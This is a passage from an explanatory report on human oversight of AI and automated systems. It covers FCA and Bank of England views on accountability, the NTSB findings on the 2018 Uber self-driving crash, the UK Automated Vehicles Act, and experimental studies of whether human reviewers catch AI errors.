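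*AI in financial services* (2026), the guidance the FCA published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision of firms and its work with those testing AI. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists governance and accountability among its main subjects. On 24 November, the FCA published a page of expectations for firms that develop or use AI agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that obligations remain with the business and its senior managers.

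The FCA therefore met the committee's deadline, but lawyers disagree about what firms should conclude from the guidance. According to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Other lawyers warned of a coming crackdown on AI failings that the FCA had detected at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. If both are right, managers could face enforcement before they know the standard they have to meet. Being reminded that they remain responsible wouldn't help the manager in Addleshaw Goddard's example work out how much testing would have been enough.

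### The argument for making someone responsible for the whole process

The Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, consider human review of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI. They want financial institutions to make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process that uses the technology, as the institutions would have done before they had it.

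For example, a bank might use AI to reply to requests from borrowers in financial difficulty. Under the approach these officials criticise, a clerk approves each reply at the end of the process, but might find nothing wrong with a well-written reply based on the wrong customer's income. Under the approach they favour, a senior manager is accountable for how the bank treats these borrowers, from the first message to the final repayment plan. She would have to consider whether the AI receives the right information, which requests it should handle, and whether customers can get a mistake corrected.

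Many firms share these doubts. The Bank of England held three roundtables in late 2025 with large international banks, UK-focused banks and insurers, and published a summary in February 2026. Several participants said that their traditional way of validating models would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread, because it relied on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs. They also thought agents had made it harder to rely on a human in the loop. Several suggested doing more to test and monitor whole systems and to limit what they can do.

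The firms had an interest in this conclusion, since human review costs money and participants said cautious risk staff might delay AI deployment. But a regulator with no such interest reached a similar view. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank conference in June, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic" and that better governance and accountability frameworks might be needed.

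Breeden's claim is narrower than the one in Risk.net. A bank could accept that nobody can approve every action an agent takes and still have a person approve the most serious ones. Breeden was also partly describing the future. Trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and shoppers still completed most agent-recommended purchases themselves.

### What a manager needs to answer for outputs she never sees

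Managers have long answered for work they didn't inspect piece by piece. A head of lending may be responsible for hundreds of loan officers and read almost none of their files. She relies on training, limits on what each officer can approve, checks on samples of files, complaints, and colleagues who tell her when something is wrong. She can answer for an AI system in much the same way if she has equivalents of these, though some are harder to arrange.

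Suppose an AI agent handles 100,000 requests a month from borrowers who want to change their repayments. If staff spent six minutes checking each one, the bank would need about 67 full-time reviewers, and approval fatigue might still make their checks unreliable. Checking a random sample can replace much of this work. If the agent fails 5% of the time, like the tool in Addleshaw Goddard's example, it will treat 5,000 borrowers badly each month. A random sample of 100 cases will contain about five of these, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1%. A manager who had competent people check such a sample could hardly claim she had no way of knowing about the failures.

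The sample will miss most rare errors, as the energy supplier's weekly check did. If the agent makes a disastrous mistake in one case in 10,000, the sample will catch one about every eight years. For these errors, the manager needs to limit what the agent can do. The agent might be free to extend a loan by three months but need a person's approval before it sends a debt to a collection agency. If 2% of requests reach that point, two reviewers could check them all with time to spare. This would keep a human in the loop where a mistake does the most harm, which the argument for process-level responsibility allows.

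An agent can also repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone looks at the monthly sample. The manager therefore needs controls that work without her, such as an automatic pause if refusals suddenly double. Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium suggested predefined circuit breakers for some high-risk uses. Others warned that a kill switch could itself cause harm, for example by blocking payments across the financial system. The bank would also need staff who could take over, and the manager should test the switch before she depends on it.

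She also has to know when the system changes. Consortium members noted that vendors may update their products at short notice and that firms may have limited control over this. A sample from March is weak evidence about a model that the vendor replaced in April. A contract that requires notice of changes, like the energy supplier's, would help only if she also had time to test the new version before borrowers encountered it.

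To do this, she needs to know what the agent is allowed to do, how it tends to fail and what evidence would show that it was failing, but she doesn't need to understand the mathematics inside the model. Effective challenge can supply much of this knowledge, because its purpose is to have someone with expertise and standing tell her what the developers have missed. The British and American approaches would work better together, especially for the generative systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. On its own, the British approach could make a manager personally responsible for an agent that no independent expert has questioned. Under the American approach, a bank could ignore excellent validators without anyone being personally accountable.

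Even with all of these safeguards, a manager can't explain why the agent refused a particular borrower if nobody looked at the case. She can answer to the FCA for the process, but the borrower needs an employee who can read the file and change the decision.

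## The 2018 Uber crash and the question of who is blamed

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have only a few seconds to prevent a death, while a bank employee reviewing a borrower's case can take several minutes and can usually reverse a bad decision later. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the driver's seat and could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering.

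The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes and prevent future ones. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras.

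### What the car detected and why it did not brake

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
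| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
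| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turning the steering wheel |

The software had detected Herzberg early enough, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore failed to predict that she would keep walking across the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators often encountered such pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train the operators for this.

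Two sets of automatic brakes might still have helped. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, the standard car also either missed a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

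Uber's own software could brake too, but Uber had limited how. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second in case the detection was false or the operator took over. It did not alert her when that second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. In Tempe, the alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

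Uber had a reason for the delay, since a car that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there is also dangerous. The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be technically reasonable. But Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and designed its own system not to brake hard when that would only soften an impact, so Vasquez was the only safeguard left.

### The operator as a safeguard on paper

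Vasquez was a human on the loop, since the car drove itself while she watched. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She met several of the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight, including having the authority and skill to intervene and an action available that would help.

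The operator's presence also reduced Arizona's scrutiny of Uber. A March 2018 executive order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the cars met a few basic safety conditions, but companies with an operator in each car did not have to submit anything. The state was in effect relying on the operator to make the test safe, without asking how Uber would keep her attentive.

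In 39 minutes on public roads on the night of the crash, the software had prompted Vasquez to take over only once, and briefly. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. Laboratory experiments have also produced this lapse. Improving the software can therefore make the person supervising it less reliable.

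Google had encountered the problem in 2013, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). The company let employees test self-driving cars on their commutes and told them to watch the road. Some typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes or fell asleep, and Google ended the experiment within weeks.

Vasquez also lacked a useful warning. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. A driver who relied on the car to alert her would have had a fifth of a second. Uber could have made the car sound an alert whenever the software repeatedly reclassified an object ahead, though operators might have begun to ignore frequent false alarms.

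Uber could have made up for some of this by supervising its operators more closely. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and Uber had no record of how often they did. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed a recording of Vasquez. On her first loop that night, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. A system that alerted her and her supervisor to this, like the one Uber installed after the crash, would have given them more than 20 minutes to act.

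### From two operators to one

When Vasquez began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, while the other recorded the software's behavior on a laptop. That autumn, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for the driver to do and that the change let it run more cars.

The NTSB agreed that the tablet simplified the work but found that the change made the remaining operator's job harder, since she now had to look away from the road to use it. She had also lost a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to phone use. Two former operators whom Uber fired for taking photographs at work told Wired that they would never have done it with someone beside them. They had an obvious motive for saying so, but the claim is plausible.

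Some of Uber's staff had doubts about the move to solo operators. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that solo drivers normally tested only more mature software and that his colleagues were very uneasy. Managers were pressing operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Some employees heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, though Uber says cost played no part in the decision. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in the self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers urging them to put a second operator back in every car and cut the size of the fleet.

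It is unclear who at Uber was responsible for acting on such a warning. The group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. The same person therefore had to keep the cars running and decide when to stop them. In the three lines model, separate risk staff would have challenged that person's decisions.

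### Who was held to account

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

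Visual Expert, a specialist's website, objects that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis, which emphasised how badly people supervise automated cars. The conclusion and the analysis are compatible, since a driver's inattention can cause a crash that her employer should have foreseen. But the evidence doesn't determine which failure to call the probable cause and which to call a contributing factor. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was predictable. He accused Uber's managers of complacency too, because they had removed the second operator when everything seemed to be going well.

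Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought the evidence was too weak or the law didn't cover what Uber had done. She also doubted that the video of the collision accurately showed what had happened, and recommended expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

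The case then went back to local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that the offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed the probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

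According to Meyer (2019), Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, though the state's governor had already suspended its permission to test there. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months later, it had two people in each car, Volvo's emergency brakes switched on, cameras that detected inattention and a separate safety department. It also limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. The company therefore had to answer for the crash, to the NTSB among others, but nobody publicly held an individual manager to account for removing the second operator or leaving the recordings unwatched.

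### Elish's moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone may explain outcomes like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

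Her argument starts with how automation divides control. Designers decide what the machine does, managers decide how people use it, and the operator handles what is left. Formal responsibility often doesn't follow this division. For example, US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even though software does most of the flying.

The operator's share of the work is also the hardest to do well. She spends most of her time watching, loses practice, and then has to take over in an emergency. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots, two of whom had mostly monitored automated aircraft. They held the nose too high and the plane stalled. The stall warning stopped when the readings became so extreme that the computer treated them as invalid. When the pilots correctly lowered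 the nose, the warning started again. The plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this plane.

Elish notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, so only the pilots seemed to have failed. News coverage strengthens the impression that people are at fault. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed human error because operators had turned off emergency cooling pumps, even though the control room had no direct gauge of how much cooling water there was and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters.

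Elish doesn't claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that no dose had been delivered. The press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed after a sudden, highly publicised accident than when the facts emerge slowly. This hypothesis is reasonable, but she bases it on a few well-known cases, which can't show how common moral crumple zones are.

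The early response to the Tempe crash fits Elish's account well. Within days, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and didn't rule out charges against the operator. But Elish was writing before the NTSB finished its investigation, when it was less clear what Vasquez had been doing.

### The operator's real duty

The reply to Elish is that Vasquez had a real duty, could have carried it out, and did not. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television programme from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59 p.m., a minute after the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down 34% of the time, nearly eleven minutes in total. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not touched it. Her lawyers later said she was reading work messages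 on a company phone while the programme played on a different phone on the passenger seat, but even if that is true, she wasn't watching the road.

Automation complacency is only a partial excuse. Someone who stares at an empty road for half an hour may stop noticing things without choosing to. But Vasquez's account began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom on that drive can't explain why the streaming started. Dozens of earlier loops without an accident might explain why she thought streaming was safe.

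*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It would not have been reasonable to expect Vasquez to respond to the alert. But her duty was to watch the road, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, so she didn't need to react instantly.

Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone. She could brake and chose where to look, so she deserves some blame, unlike the recruiter who never saw the rejected applications. She had no control over the missing second operator, the disabled automatic braking, the late alert or the unwatched recordings. Uber knew that operators used their phones because it had repeatedly caught them. Like Thompson's oil executive, Uber's managers can therefore be responsible for the accident without having foreseen her exact mistake.

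Her guilt therefore doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility. Punishing her might make other operators more careful, but it would do little about the complacency that affects even conscientious ones. Uber had the power to make most of the changes that would have protected the next pedestrian.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car passes the self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government must authorise the car, and a company, such as its manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. The Act calls this company the authorised self-driving entity.

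The person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors can't charge her with offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The regulator instead investigates the company, and can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or gives it false safety information, and its senior managers can be personally liable. Under an earlier 2018 law, the car's insurer compensates the victims of a crash that the car causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

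The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and the car's condition. The immunity doesn't cover some parking offences or unpaid tolls. The main exception is that she loses her immunity if the car issues a "transition demand" and she hasn't taken control by the end of the period it allows. But she must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to take over, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who fails to respond. An alert sounded a fifth of a second before a collision could not, therefore, pass responsibility back to her.

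The Act would probably not have protected Vasquez. Uber's car was a prototype that needed constant monitoring, so it would have failed the self-driving test. A safety driver in a British trial of such a car can still be prosecuted for the way it drives. The authorisation decision also matters greatly under the Act, because if the government wrongly accepts that a car needs no monitoring, the user-in-charge may legitimately be looking elsewhere when the car fails.

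Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government still has to write most of the detailed rules. In June 2025 it announced plans to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. It also announced plans to allow small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, people who use driver-assistance systems in their own cars in 2026 are still legally the drivers and have no immunity.

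## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Researchers have tried to measure in experiments how often people fail to catch a machine's mistakes, since a single crash can't show this. They usually give people advice from an AI system, some of it wrong, and record what people do with it. The results matter to governments because many of their rules assume that a human reviewer will catch the errors.

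### Green's critique of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other papers from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen, including Canada's directive, emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven, including the original proposal for the EU AI Act, call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, which is close to what Gaube and colleagues call real-time oversight.

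Green found that these policies rarely cite evidence that people can do this job, and that most research suggests they can't do it reliably. Police in London overestimated the accuracy of a facial recognition system's matches by a factor of three. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, which increased detention, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. However, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

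Green also argues that ineffective oversight does harm because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

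Green proposes instead that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. The algorithm should have a smaller role the more the decision depends on individual circumstances and the less trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it would have to test the arrangement on laypeople and then on practitioners, and show that the reviewers improve the results. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, approves surveillance technology. A policy brief on the EU AI Act by Walter (2023) for ZEW, a German economic research institute, similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails.

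Green's proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, who are also best able to change it. Its drawback is that where evidence is missing, Green would usually leave the decision to people alone, and they make mistakes too. An agency could spend a year testing its reviewers while its officials kept making worse decisions than the algorithm would have.

### A test with recruiters and bankers

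The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would resist discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" models used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

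Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. Those with an AI saw its overall grade for each applicant and how each characteristic affected that grade. The researchers also warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They favoured women when working without AI. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

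Automation bias doesn't explain this well, because the professionals did not follow either AI closely. When the AI's grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even this weak influence changed the direction of the discrimination. The choice of model therefore affected fairness more than the presence of a trained person did, which supports Green's emphasis on the people who select the system.

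However, the experiment is a limited test of oversight because nobody asked the professionals to look for discrimination, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. Most of them would have earned more by following the AI, including the discriminatory one. A recruiter whose employer rewards fair hiring might behave differently. But participants in follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so the incentive may be realistic.

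### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The paper compared 370 results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

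On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
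|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong. This hypothesis fits both rows of the table.

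The AI used in these experiments is out of date, since models have improved a great deal since 2023. If the pattern still holds, better models will make the reviewer's job harder, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. The results also varied so widely that the average is of little use for judging any particular workplace.

### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

Reviewers can correct many of an AI system's errors and still barely reduce the total if they also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 500 (5%) are wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the errors, removing 200, but wrongly overturn 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, adding 190. The total falls from 500 to 490. At three minutes per decision, the review takes 500 hours.

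Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review removes *e* × *h* of the errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *f*, so it reduces the total only if:

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

This rearranges to *h* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*. With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, so reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. In the example they are 20 times as likely, so they only just help. The calculation assumes that overturning a wrong decision produces the right one, which is true of a yes-or-no decision but not of a diagnosis with dozens of possible answers.

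*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains why telling reviewers to be more suspicious can mislead. It uses signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to distinguish errors from correct outputs separately from how much evidence they want before they act. Ability is usually written *d′* and equals *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The reviewers in the example have a *d′* of about 1.8. The table shows what happens if their ability stays the same but they intervene more or less readily, or if the AI improves.

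| Situation | Errors before review | Corrected | Newly created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (40% of errors corrected, 2% of correct decisions overturned) | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| More suspicious (56% and 5%) | 500 | 280 | 475 | 695 |
| More selective (30% and 1%) | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Better AI, original reviewers (2% of decisions wrong) | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 |

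The suspicious reviewers catch the most AI errors, but the most errors also remain after their review. In the last row, the reviewers are unchanged, but the AI makes so few errors that they introduce more than they correct. An organisation that counted only the errors its reviewers caught would miss both problems.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If missing a bleed in the brain is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, the original reviewers leave harm equal to 3,190 false alarms, the selective ones 3,595 and the suspicious ones 2,675, so suspicion becomes the best policy. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule on the best threshold for intervening. A reviewer should require stronger evidence when errors are rare or false alarms are harmful, and weaker evidence when misses are harmful.

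This matters for laws that warn reviewers about one kind of mistake. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that because Article 14 of the Act mentions only automation bias, providers may have an incentive to design systems that encourage people to overcorrect. The resulting errors would harm the deployer and might also harm people affected when a reviewer overturns a correct decision.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* shows that catching errors more often need not make final decisions more accurate. In the study, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI. The second readers were more sceptical of the AI. After adjustment for whether the first opinion was right, they had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when a mistaken first opinion came from the AI. Yet final accuracy was 80.8% with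 the AI and 85.0% with a human first reader, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

### Which errors people miss

Detection rates depend heavily on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand to imitate mistakes language models had made on the same kind of task.

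People can compare a number with a table fairly well, but they find it much harder to catch a fluent mistake about what the number means. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the figure itself was garbled, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Only 21% of participants accepted a figure that was correct for a technical reason.

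These reviewers still did much better than no review. In the part of the task that counted, four of the seven figures were wrong, so accepting everything would have scored 43%, but participants scored about 67%. At that error rate, the break-even ratio is only 0.75, so false alarms hardly matter. If 95% of the figures had been correct, the same reviewers could easily have made the data worse.

A study needs to compare reviewers with a baseline of accepting every output. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines people judging an AI system that they know is usually right. It calls for more rigorous baselines of this kind and finds that it isn't easy to give these judges useful help.

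Doctors can be more vulnerable to AI errors than the participants in Beck's study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

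Agents give the reviewer a longer record to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people verifying the work of AI agents. With a standard display that listed every step alongside summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects on the result. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A company that judged the new display by whether its staff liked it could wrongly conclude that oversight had improved.

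Experiments like these may not reflect everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that empirical research on oversight consists mostly of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Researchers also plant far more errors than most organisations would tolerate, because they need enough to measure. In a real job, where errors are rarer, reviewers might grow complacent, as the NTSB concluded Vasquez had. They might also try harder because a real patient or applicant depends on them.

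One hospital pilot suggests that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the New York hospital system used AI to draft summaries of 100 patients' stays. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI's drafts than of doctors' drafts, but senior doctors reviewing the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts.

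### What makes reviewers more effective

General training in AI does not seem to be enough for reviewers to catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. Doctors whose version of ChatGPT contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version did not. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

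Experience in the underlying task looks more useful. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when the AI raised false alarms on them. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. The study was small, with 30 ratings in each group, and Dratsch's experts did much worse, but in both studies the most experienced readers were the hardest to mislead.

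**Warnings about particular cases.** A randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors, the control group, saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

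This is one of the better results, though the interval is wide and the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. It also fits poorly with the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. The results may differ because the traffic light came from other models. An AI can display high confidence in a wrong answer, but three others may disagree with it. If all of them made the same mistake, a green light could make the doctor less careful.

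If people write down their own answer before they see the AI's, they should be less likely to adopt its mistakes. Green cites experiments in which this helped. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they gave their own answer first and 85% if they saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

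The trial measured overall performance with a strong AI, which scored 87% by itself, so it doesn't show whether doctors catch more planted errors when they answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. Among the doctors who answered first, seeing the AI's answer improved their decisions in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. When the doctor went first, the AI could see the doctor's answer. In a sample of these cases, its supposedly independent list unexpectedly contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers first.

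Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between the time people spent and their accuracy. After allowing for other factors, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more careful people. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence.

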